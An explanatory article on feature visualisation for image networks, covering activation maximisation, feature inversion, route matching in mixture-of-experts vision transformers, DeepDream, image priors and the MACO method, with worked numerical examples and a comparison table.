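# Feature visualisation by optimising an image to match a network's activations or routing, and what the images can and cannot show

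## Background: activations, routers and gradients with respect to an image

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for studying a trained neural network by making images that produce a chosen response inside it. A researcher picks an internal quantity, such as the output of one artificial neuron, and starts from random noise or a photograph. A program then changes the pixels in many small steps, each of which moves that quantity closer to a target. The network does not change during this process. People study the resulting synthetic image, hoping to learn what the network responds to.

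Feature visualisation has a precedent in neuroscience, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly at edges of a particular orientation. They had to try pictures one after another, but a researcher who knows every connection in an artificial network can calculate which pixel changes would raise a neuron's response. Researchers can also search existing photographs for ones that activate the neuron strongly, but the results can be ambiguous. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates it, they can't tell from that picture alone whether the neuron responded to the bird or the branch.

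### From pixels to activations

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters a network as a list of 150,528 numbers, the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel. An image classifier turns that list into one score per category. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a classifier typical of its time, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet to tell 1000 categories apart.

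The network turns pixels into scores through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative values with zero). The results are the layer's activations for that image. Training adjusts the weights.

A convolutional network groups its weights into small filters, each covering a window a few pixels wide. A filter slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The network of Simonyan and his co-authors had 64 channels in its first layer and 256 in each of the next four. Filters in the second layer slide over the channels of the first, so their activations depend on a larger area of the image and on combinations of simpler patterns.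 The last layers have no grid, and each of the 1000 final scores depends on the entire image.

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert write a single neuron as $\text{layer}_n[x,y,z]$, the value at position $(x,y)$ in channel $z$ of layer $n$, and the whole channel as $\text{layer}_n[:,:,z]$. A unit is either of these, reduced to one number (for a channel, usually the mean over positions). The literature uses the word more loosely. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably.

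A classifier's last step converts the scores $S_c$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. The denominator includes every score, so $P_c$ can rise either because $S_c$ went up or because the other scores went down.

### Patches and attention

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) does not use sliding filters. It cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels on a side. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 of them. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of fixed length, 768 numbers in the smallest model and 1280 in the largest. The network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position, since the later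 layers would otherwise treat the patches as unordered. Papers often call the result a token, the term for a piece of text in language modelling.

Attention layers then alternate with MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). In an attention layer, the network compares each patch's vector with every other patch's, turns the comparison scores into weights with a softmax, and adds a weighted mix of the patches' contents to the patch's own vector. The MLP, a small two-layer network, then processes each patch separately, using the same parameters for all of them. Because attention spans the image from the first layer on, a patch's vector soon describes more than its own 16-pixel square and can depend on anything in the image, which complicates any claim about what a transformer does with a particular patch in its deeper layers.

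### Routers

In the networks described so far, every weight takes part in processing every image. A routed network instead contains alternative blocks of computation, or modules, and a small classifier called a router selects which of them will process each patch next. The simplest case is the mixture-of-experts layer, whose modules go by the name of experts. It replaces a transformer's single MLP with several parallel ones and runs only $k$ of them for any given patch. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the standard recipe for language models, and it carries over to images unchanged. For a patch with vector $x$:

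- The router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, $h(x) = W_r x$.
- A softmax turns the scores into probabilities $g_i(x)$.
- The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities (the set $T$) and skips the rest.
- The output is the weighted sum $y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$, where $E_i(x)$ is what expert $i$ computes.

Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives roughly 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and with $k = 2$ the layer runs the first two experts and returns $0.64\,E_1(x) + 0.24\,E_2(x)$. Running only some of the experts saves computation. Typical models have between 8 and 128 experts per layer, and Lasy and colleagues cite designs that use only 2 to 15% of their parameters on any one input.

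Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, built such layers into vision transformers and settled on 32 experts with $k$ equal to 1 or 2. Their routers choose experts for each patch separately, so two parts of one photograph can go through different experts. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-ViE*, also use 32 experts per layer, but they replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each expert independently, and add shared experts that run on every patch regardless of the router. A record of the router's choices therefore leaves out the shared experts' computation.

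A router "outputs a control signal that governs expert selection" (*Toward Structural Multimodal Representations*, 2026) and leaves the patch's vector unchanged. The patch's route is the sequence of these selections from the first routed layer to the last. In a mixture-of-experts model the layers come in a fixed order, so the route lists which expert or experts ran at each layer. In *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025) remove the fixed order, so a patch can visit any modules in any sequence. They call the route a path when $k$ is 1 and a ribbon when $k$ is larger.

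Routes are coarse compared with activations. With 32 experts and $k = 2$, a patch has 496 possible pairs of experts at each layer, whereas its activation is a vector of several hundred real numbers. Some choices also depend on small differences in the router's scores. The small random noise that Riquelme and colleagues add to these scores changed about 15% of the choices in earlier layers, but only 2 to 3% in deeper ones.

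### The gradient with respect to the image

The gradient of a quantity with respect to a list of numbers is the list of its sensitivities, i.e. how fast the quantity changes as each number changes. Training uses the gradient of an error measure with respect to the weights. The algorithm that computes it, back-propagation, starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, and then each weight takes a small step that reduces the error. Nothing obliges the calculation to stop at the weights. Carried through to the input, it gives the sensitivity of any activation to every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues describe their method in just these terms: the same back-propagation as in training, but with the weights fixed and the image as the thing to optimise. For an activation $a$ and an image $x$, one step is

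$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size. Repeating this step is gradient ascent on the image.

For a unit in the first layer, the activation before any nonlinearity is a weighted sum $a = w \cdot x$ plus a constant, where $w$ is the unit's filter. The gradient is therefore $w$ for every image $x$, and each step adds a small multiple of the filter to the image. Without a constraint, the activation would grow without limit. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) therefore holds the norm of the image constant. Under that constraint, the image that maximises a first-layer unit's activation is a scaled copy of its filter.

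One layer further up, the activation is $a = v \cdot \sigma(Wx)$, with $W$ holding the first-layer filters, $\sigma$ the nonlinearity and $v$ the unit's own weights. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} = v^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(Wx)\big)\,W$$

This is still a weighted sum of first-layer filters, but the weights now depend on the current image through $\sigma'(Wx)$. The program therefore has to recompute the gradient after every step, and different starting images can in principle lead to different results. But in the small networks that Erhan's group studied, most runs from nine random starts arrived at about the same pattern. In large networks, plain gradient ascent tends to end in high-frequency noise, so practical methods add an image prior, which is an assumption about what images look like.

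The same derivative is also used to make saliency maps, which people sometimes confuse with feature visualisation. A saliency map comes from a single backward pass on an ordinary photograph and shows which pixels most affect the score for that photograph, without creating a new image.

A tiny change in the pixels usually leaves a router's top experts the same, so the derivative of the top-$k$ choice is zero almost everywhere, and where the choice does switch, it jumps. The probabilities behind the choice vary smoothly and provide a usable gradient. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, trains its routers by ordinary back-propagation, with gradients passing through each router to its inputs. In an image network, such gradients eventually reach the pixels. But if a layer picks the top expert before applying the softmax, then with $k = 1$ the chosen expert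 gets probability 1 whatever its score was, and the gradient vanishes. Riquelme and colleagues apply the softmax first for this reason.

### Three kinds of target

Optimising an image's pixels requires a target. Activation maximisation adjusts them to make one chosen activation as large as possible, to find what that unit responds to most strongly. The target can also be a group of units or a whole layer.

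Researchers use feature inversion to find out what information about an image a layer's activations retain. They record all of the layer's activations $\Phi(x_0)$ for a reference image $x_0$, then search for an image $x$ that produces the same activations, typically by minimising $\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2$.

Route matching also starts from a reference image, but keeps only the routers' choices for each patch. It then optimises a new image to raise the probability that the routers make the same choices for its patches. The aim is to find out how much of the picture the choices alone determine.

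*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) puts activation maximisation and feature inversion in a single class, "input reconstruction". Route matching would probably fit that definition too. This grouping hides a difference, because a viewer has to judge the result of activation maximisation on its own but can compare the result of feature inversion or route matching with an original image. If a yellow pepper is pink in the reconstruction, either the target did not fix the colour or the optimisation failed to find it.

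### From 2009 to 2025

Erhan and colleagues introduced the name "activation maximization" in a technical report of June 2009. They applied the method to networks trained without labels on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12 pixels. In December 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet classifier, by their account the first to do so. Because the classifier was trained with labels, the output neuron for each category was known in advance, which made it easy to choose a target. Feature inversion for such networks followed within about a year. On 18 June 2015 Google published *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the post behind DeepDream, which amplifies whatever a chosen layer already detects in a photograph. Miller's *DeepDream* dates the first of these pictures to the early hours of 18 May and credits Mordvintsev with the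 idea of fixing the connections and changing the image, but the 2009 report and the 2013 paper had already done this. DeepDream's novelty lay more in targeting a whole layer at once and in the strange pictures that resulted.

*Feature Visualization* (November 2017) presented images for the channels of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and systematically described the techniques that make such images readable. In 2025, Cowsik and colleagues introduced route matching. They took their image parametrisation and random transformations, and the code for both, from the 2017 article and changed the objective. Single neurons are no longer the usual target of activation maximisation. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of values, most of them zero.

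## Maximising one unit, one direction or a whole layer

For a chosen activation $a(x)$, Erhan and colleagues write activation maximisation as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} a(x)$$

where the norm $\lVert x \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. If 0 stands for mid-grey, the norm measures an image's overall contrast, so the constraint gives every candidate the same amount of contrast to distribute. The program takes a gradient step and then rescales the image to the required norm:

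$$x_{t+1} = \rho\,\frac{x_t + \epsilon\,\partial a/\partial x}{\lVert x_t + \epsilon\,\partial a/\partial x \rVert}$$

Erhan's group set $\rho$ to the average norm of the training images and ended the optimisation once the activation had almost stopped rising. Other versions replace the fixed norm with a penalty, or run for a set number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1000 steps.

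### A linear unit

Take a unit that covers 3 × 3 pixels and has this filter:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter's activation is the sum of the right column minus the sum of the left one, so it responds to a vertical edge with the bright side on the right. If we fix the image's norm at 3 and start from a uniform image in which every pixel is 1, the activation starts at 0. With a step size of 0.5, the first three steps raise it to 2.78, 4.76 and 5.96, and it then levels off at 7.35. The left column gets darker and the right one brighter. The middle column doesn't affect the activation, and it fades to mid-grey because every rescaling shrinks it. In the final image each row is −1.22, 0, 1.22, which is the filter multiplied by 1.22.

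No other image of that norm does better. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w \cdot x \le \lVert w \rVert \lVert x \rVert = \sqrt{6} \times 3 \approx 7.35$, with equality only when $x$ is a positive multiple of $w$. An image with a bright right column and mid-grey everywhere else reaches only 5.20, because it puts all its contrast into half of the filter. The optimisation reaches the best image from every starting image except an exact negative of the filter, where the gradient step and the rescaling cancel out.

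### Why restarts differ

Now add a second layer, with a unit that responds to the edge in either polarity but somewhat less to the reversed one:

$$a(x) = \max(0,\, w \cdot x) + 0.8\,\max(0,\, -w \cdot x)$$

This function has two peaks, the image from before at 7.35 and its negative at 5.88. A run that starts from noise slightly brighter on the left climbs to the lower peak and stays there, because every small change to the image then lowers the activation. You can't tell from the finished image that another image would produce a higher activation.

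A unit deep in a network combines thousands of such terms, and the gradient changes whenever one of them switches on or off. The unit's activation may peak at different views of one object or at different objects altogether. Erhan's group was therefore surprised that restarts agreed in their 2009 experiments. For each unit, they kept whichever of nine results activated it most. They also fed each optimised image back into the network and recorded the other units in the layer. The targeted unit usually responded far more than the rest, so the images were fairly specific to their targets.

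In larger models, an image optimised for one target can also activate others. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a network that predicts human brain-scan responses to video, and maximised the predicted response of one brain region at a time. This tended to raise the predicted responses of many regions at once, so they subtracted the average prediction for the rest of the cortex from the objective. Even then, the image for visual area V3 produced a higher prediction for neighbouring V4 (0.251) than for V3 itself (0.179).

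They ran five random starts per region and report that the results differ in geometry but not in category. For the region that responds to faces, the runs produced eyes, noses and jaw outlines in different arrangements. However, they replaced one of the five displayed face images with the clearest face their method had ever produced, so the set probably looks more face-like than five ordinary runs would. Five runs are also too few to rule out other peaks. Choosing the restart with the highest activation doesn't resolve these problems, because that image is not always the most readable.

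### Neurons, channels and class scores

A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on a limited area of the image. Maximising it draws a pattern in that area and leaves the other pixels unchanged, because their gradient is zero. The channel objective averages the same filter's output over all positions, so every additional copy of the pattern raises it and the image tends to fill up with repeats. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from this objective. For a vision transformer, Zhu and Cangelosi do the equivalent by picking one entry of the patch vectors at some layer and aggregating it over all patches.

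Their images for the middle and deep layers of MobileNet, a small convolutional classifier, contain a lot of repetitive tiling. They suggest this tiling may help the network tolerate changes of pose and scale. But an objective that rewards repetition would produce tiling whether or not the network benefits from it, so the tiling is weak evidence about the network.

To visualise an output category, one can maximise either the score $S_c$ before the softmax or the probability $P_c$ after it. Suppose a classifier has two categories and both score 2, which gives each a probability of 0.5. Raising the first score to 5 lifts the first category's probability to 0.95. Lowering the second score to −1 has the same effect, without the image containing any more evidence for the first category. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the score. They also tried maximising the probability, but the results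 were less distinct.

Olah and his co-authors also got better images from scores, but are less sure why. Ascent through a softmax may be harder. In the two-category case, the derivative of $P_c$ with respect to $S_c$ is $P_c(1-P_c)$, which falls from 0.25 to about 0.05 as the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.95. They tried an equivalent objective that is easier to optimise and saw no improvement over raw probabilities, which somewhat supports the original explanation.

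### Directions in activation space

A single neuron may be the wrong thing to maximise because it can respond to several different things. One neuron in GoogLeNet responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. One can instead maximise a weighted combination of a layer's activations, $v \cdot f_l(x)$, where $f_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ and $v$ is a direction in the space of such lists. Maximising a single neuron is the special case where $v$ has one 1 and zeros elsewhere. When Olah's group added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, optimisation produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions also gave interpretable images, though less often than single neurons.

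Concept vectors are directions that researchers fit to labelled examples. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained a linear classifier on activations of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, to separate 50 photographs that contain a car from 50 that don't. The weights of that classifier, scaled to length 1, are the "car" direction. They then maximised

$$\frac{f_l(x) \cdot v}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert}$$

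The division stops an image from gaining merely by making all activations larger.

The optimised image for "car" also contained stretches of road and vegetation. To test how much such surroundings contribute, Lysnæs-Larsen's group collected photographs that the first classifier had wrongly accepted as containing the concept, and trained a second classifier to recognise them. Across 148 concepts, these second classifiers had no example of the real concept in training but still detected it with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones. Removing the component that the two "car" directions share made the road and vegetation much fainter. It is unclear whether ResNet50 itself was at fault, but the image revealed a fault in the direction that a researcher relying on the label "car" and the accuracy figure would have missed.

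A sparse autoencoder learns features without anyone naming the concepts in advance. *SALVE* trains one on the 512 activations just before the output of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. Its encoder is linear, so each feature is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, and maximising a feature also means moving along a direction. Maximising one feature turned noise into vague circles and then into the dimpled surface of golf balls. However, the network's last round of training covered only ten categories, including "golf ball", so maximising the class score might well have produced a similar picture.

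*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained a single set of 6144 features to describe three vision models at once, then maximised the same feature in each model separately and compared the images. For simple features such as curves, DinoV2 gave patterns at a much larger scale than the other two models did.

A feature can also change its meaning during a computation. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) targets a feature of a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise over many steps. Optimising for one feature produced human figures from various random seeds at two of the three steps where it is most active, and plain, empty images at the third. The target can also be a group of neurons, as in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which maximises the summed activation of all the neurons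 that contributed to a particular prediction.

### Several images for one unit

Restarting the optimisation may lead to the same maximum each time, even when a unit responds to quite different things. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, therefore optimise a batch of images together so that they all activate the unit strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. They use this to find which changes to an image don't affect the unit's response.

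The version in *Feature Visualization* measures difference by texture. For each image it computes a matrix $G$ whose entry $G_{ij}$ is the sum, over all positions, of channel $i$'s activation times channel $j$'s. This matrix records which patterns occur together and discards where they occur. The program then adds a term to the objective that penalises similarity between the matrices of any two images in the batch:

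$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a \rVert\,\lVert G_b \rVert}$$

For one GoogLeNet unit, ordinary optimisation produced eyes beneath downward curves, and a viewer would probably have concluded that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse batch included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit detects fur texture instead. Photographs that activate the unit supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. The added term can also introduce details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

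### DeepDream

DeepDream targets a whole layer and starts from a photograph. Google's notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, released in July 2015, does it as follows with GoogLeNet:

1. Make three reduced copies of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the one before. For a photograph 1024 pixels wide, the copies are about 731, 522 and 373 pixels wide. Begin with the smallest.
2. Shift the image by a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction and run it through the network as far as the chosen layer.
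3. Set the gradient at that layer equal to the layer's activations, and back-propagate from there to the pixels.
4. Divide the resulting pixel gradient by its mean absolute value, multiply it by a step size of 1.5 and add it to the image. Undo the shift and clip the pixels to the valid range.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, subtract the reduced photograph, which leaves only the detail that the process has added. Enlarge this detail, add it to the next larger copy and go back to step 2, until the full-size image has had its ten rounds.

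Step 3 makes strong responses grow. The gradient at the layer determines how much each activation influences the pixels, so a unit with activation 4 gets four times the influence of a unit with activation 1. The activations are the exact gradient of half their summed squares, since the derivative of $\tfrac{1}{2}a_i^2$ is $a_i$, although Guerzhoy (2016) calls this step "a hack" in the lecture slides *Deep Dream* and denies that it is a gradient. The notebook's stated objective is the norm of the activations, whose gradient points in the same direction and differs only in length. Step 4 removes this difference by normalising the gradient.

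TensorFlow's DeepDream tutorial maximises the mean activation instead, which gives strong and weak responses equal influence at the layer and still produces dreamlike images. Units that a rectifier has set to zero pass no gradient back, so this version too can only build on units that are already active. The tutorial first runs at a single scale, where the output is noisy and low in resolution, and its patterns all have the same level of detail. Working at several scales helps because the network's filters have a fixed size in pixels. A shape drawn on the smallest copy of the image becomes large in the final picture, and later rounds fill it with finer detail.

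The repetition creates a feedback loop. If part of a cloud weakly activates units for birds, the first step makes it slightly more bird-like, those units then respond more strongly, and a detailed bird appears after some tens of steps. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that the photograph influences what appears, with horizons tending to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. If a user repeatedly zooms in slightly on the output and runs the process again, the original photograph eventually stops mattering and certain patterns keep coming back. This is consistent with an objective that has many peaks, some of them much easier to reach than others. A DeepDream image shows what kinds of pattern a layer can amplify, but it can't tie a pattern to any one unit because every unit in the layer contributes.

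### Why not just collect photographs?

It would be simpler to search a large dataset for the photographs that activate a unit most. Erhan's group saw two difficulties with this: deciding how many photographs to keep and working out what they have in common. The second is hard because things that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs. For example, one unit might respond only to dumbbells, and another to both dumbbells and the arms lifting them. If nearly every dumbbell in the dataset has an arm attached, the two units will have much the same top photographs. Optimisation from noise can tell them apart, because the objective rewards arm-like pixels only if they raise the activation.

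In Google's 2015 post, Mordvintsev's group optimised images for the category "dumbbell", and the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. They suggest that the network may never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm. The arms can hardly have come from the image prior, which required little more than correlation between neighbouring pixels, so arms seem to have raised this network's dumbbell score. The images don't show whether the network needed an arm to recognise a dumbbell, because optimisation adds anything that raises the score, necessary or not. Testing the network on a few photographs of dumbbells lying on a floor would have answered this, but the post doesn't mention such a test.

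Thasarathan and colleagues found something similar in a feature they call "brown grass". It activates over the grass in natural photographs, but the optimised images for some of their models include birds, which suggests that animals also contribute to its activation.

Photographs have the advantage of covering moderate activations as well as extreme ones. They are also naturally varied, whereas optimisation has to be made to produce variety. In the dog-fur case, the two methods worked best together, with the synthetic images suggesting an explanation and the photographs providing a test of it.

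### Ascent without constraints

The argument for synthesis is that the program can draw anything, but that freedom also causes the method to fail. On a large image classifier, plain gradient ascent from noise produces more noise, in a dense, high-frequency pattern that looks like nothing recognisable but activates the unit very strongly. Olah and his co-authors found that carefully tuning the step size didn't prevent this. If the run is long enough, traces of what the unit detects in ordinary pictures usually appear, but the noise dominates them.

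They don't claim to understand the effect fully. Part of the cause seems to be that many networks shrink their grids of activations from layer to layer, by moving filters several pixels at a time or by pooling neighbouring values into one. Back-propagation through such a layer gives some pixels systematically larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, and every step adds some of that pattern to the image. Erhan's networks had no layers of this kind, which may be one reason why plain ascent worked on them. The noise also resembles adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately chosen pixel changes that cause a classifier to make mistakes. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, as Zhu and Cangelosi point out, so training does little to constrain how a network responds to high ones.

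Milder forms persist even when the method restricts fine detail. Bladon and Bent's optimised greyscale image produced a predicted face-region response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 from a photograph of a face. Allowing colour raised the response only to 0.343 and mostly added a fine pink and teal texture on top of the face. Fixing the norm, as in the 2009 formulation, does not prevent this, because the norm limits an image's total contrast but not how its pixels are arranged. Shuffling a photograph's pixels into noise leaves its norm unchanged.

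## How image priors decide what appears

An image prior has to restrict how the pixels are arranged, as well as how much contrast they have. The most direct way is to choose a penalty $R(x)$ that is large for images unlike photographs, and to maximise

$$a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out, this is the same as picking the single most probable image under a distribution proportional to $\exp(a(x) - \lambda R(x))$. The factor $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$ acts as a statement of which images are likely in the first place, even if the researcher only meant to remove some noise. The finished picture reflects the unit and the penalty together, and nothing in it marks which part came from which.

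*Feature Visualization* places priors on a scale from no prior to choosing only among existing photographs. Choosing among photographs brings back the problem of the dumbbell and the arm. Stronger priors make the images more realistic, but also more likely to include things that merely tend to occur alongside what the network responds to.

### Penalties on pixels

The weakest common penalty is the squared norm, $R(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$. Its gradient is $x$, so every step shrinks all pixels towards mid-grey by the same proportion, and a pixel keeps a strong colour only if the unit's gradient keeps pushing it there. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues interprets the penalty as a Gaussian prior centred on grey. The penalty removes extreme colours but, like the fixed norm of 2009, does not specifically suppress fine noise.

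Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. In its squared form,

$$R(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j \text{ neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

and the gradient at a pixel is four times the difference between that pixel and the average of its four neighbours. Each step therefore pulls every pixel towards its surroundings. Suppose the penalty's step size is 0.1. In a checkerboard of +1 and −1, a single step shrinks every value to 0.2 or −0.2. A smooth ramp from dark to light doesn't change at all, because each pixel already equals the average of its neighbours. But at a sharp straight edge between −1 and +1, the pixels next to the edge move to −0.8 and 0.8, and over further steps the edge turns into a ramp.

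This slightly blurs the image, and some methods blur it directly at every step instead of computing a penalty. Olah's group notes that both approaches suppress real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, does less damage to edges. Because all these methods can soften outlines, soft outlines in the result are not evidence that the unit prefers them.

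These penalties control only small neighbourhoods. An image made this way for "bell pepper" often has pieces of pepper scattered all over it, as the 2019 survey shows. Such images fit two explanations. The classifier may have learned only local cues such as shiny green skin, or adding another piece of skin may be easier for an optimiser working pixel by pixel than assembling a whole pepper.

### Random transformations

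Another approach is to move the image slightly before each step, so that the program maximises an average over random transformations $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big]$$

It estimates this average with a new random draw at each step. For a linear unit, averaging the activation over shifted images is equivalent to averaging shifted copies of the filter. Take a filter for fine stripes, $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, and let the image move by zero or one pixel with equal probability. The averaged filter is $(0.5, 0, 0, 0, -0.5)$. The stripes cancel, and the highest average activation for a given image norm falls to 35% of its value without shifts. For the edge filter $(-1, 0, 1)$, the average is $(-0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, a slightly wider edge that keeps 71% of the activation.

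Shifting the image suppresses patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixel grid, such as the checkerboards that strided layers create in the gradient. Rotation and scaling have a similar effect, which grows with distance from the centre. A rotation of 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 9 pixels. At each of 2560 steps, Olah and his co-authors padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding.

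A colour shift multiplies each colour channel by a random factor and adds a random constant. The parts of the gradient that depend on a particular tint then change from step to step and partly cancel, while the parts that depend on light and dark mostly persist. The optimisation therefore finds shapes that work in many tints, and the tint of the final picture is close to arbitrary. Colour shifts are one possible cause when a route-matched image has the wrong colours.

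Pixel noise that starts strong and decays to zero smooths the objective, because the program in effect climbs the average activation over many nearby images. In the earlier example of a unit that responds to an edge in either polarity, any run without noise that starts with $w \cdot x$ below zero ends at the lower of two peaks. With noise of standard deviation 1 in each pixel, the average slope leads to the higher peak from any start with $w \cdot x$ above about −0.34. As the noise fades, the original objective returns and finer detail can form. Noise can therefore change which of a unit's preferred patterns appears, as well as how clean it looks.

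### Optimising frequencies instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. A Fourier coefficient records the strength and position of one wave. *Feature Visualization* optimises these coefficients and computes the pixels from them:

$$x = C\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}(s \odot z)$$

Here $z$ holds the numbers the program adjusts, $s$ scales each frequency, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform and $C$ mixes three colour channels into red, green and blue. The scale $s_f$ at frequency $f$ is roughly $1/f$, because the amplitude of the waves in photographs falls at about that rate as frequency rises.

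A plain gradient step applies the scale twice, once when the chain rule passes the gradient back to $z$ and once when $z$ becomes an image. For equal pixel gradients, a wave with 32 cycles across the image therefore grows 1024 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle. Olah's group used the Adam optimiser, which gives all coefficients steps of similar size, so their ratio is closer to 32. Broad shapes form first, and fine detail appears only where the gradient keeps adding to it.

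Mathematicians call this preconditioning. It changes the direction of steepest ascent but leaves the peaks where they are, so in principle it isn't a prior. But the objective has many peaks, and a different direction leads to different ones. Olah and his co-authors couldn't settle whether their method only speeds up the search or also biases it. Ordinary ascent kept producing better images as they ran it for exponentially longer, which suggests that the method speeds up the search. But with every other regulariser turned off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

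The matrix $C$ accounts for the way red, green and blue mostly rise and fall together in photographs. The researchers measured the covariance $\Sigma$ of the three channels in the training images and factored it as $\Sigma = CC^{\top}$ (a Cholesky decomposition). A plain gradient step in the new coordinates changes a pixel's colour by $\Sigma$ times the ordinary gradient. If each channel had variance 1 and each pair a correlation of 0.9, a step towards lighter or darker would be 28 times as long as a step towards a purer hue for a gradient of the same size. Muted colours in an image made this way may therefore come from $C$.

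### MACO

These techniques worked on GoogLeNet but do worse on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier method on a vision transformer to make ten images for each of the 1000 ImageNet categories. On average, these images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. The group didn't see this in older networks such as VGG. Scaling the Fourier coefficients slows the growth of high frequencies but doesn't stop it.

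Their method, MACO, does stop them. It writes each coefficient as $r e^{i\varphi}$, where the magnitude $r$ is the strength of a wave and the phase $\varphi$ is its position. It sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs, and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

The gradient can shift the waves but can't strengthen any of them. This is much stricter than the fixed norm of 2009, which fixes only the sum of the waves' squared magnitudes. MACO optimises phase because experiments on human vision found that people recognised objects mainly by phase. Random phases also satisfy the constraint and give a cloudy texture, so MACO adds random crops that cover 25% of the image on average and uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel.

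Fel and colleagues compared 500 images per method, each made for an ImageNet category. Lower scores are better on the first two measures below, and higher scores are better on the third.

| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from photographs of the category | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| Fréchet inception distance (FID) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
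| | Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| Accuracy of six other classifiers on the images (%) | MACO | 64–96 | 48–84 | 82–97 |
| | Fourier | 25–61 | 25–62 | 20–64 |

The first two measures give higher scores to images that resemble photographs, and MACO copies its magnitudes from photographs, so it had some built-in advantage. The third is more convincing because the other classifiers were not used to make the images. However, an image that correctly showed a quirk of one particular network would also score lower on this measure.

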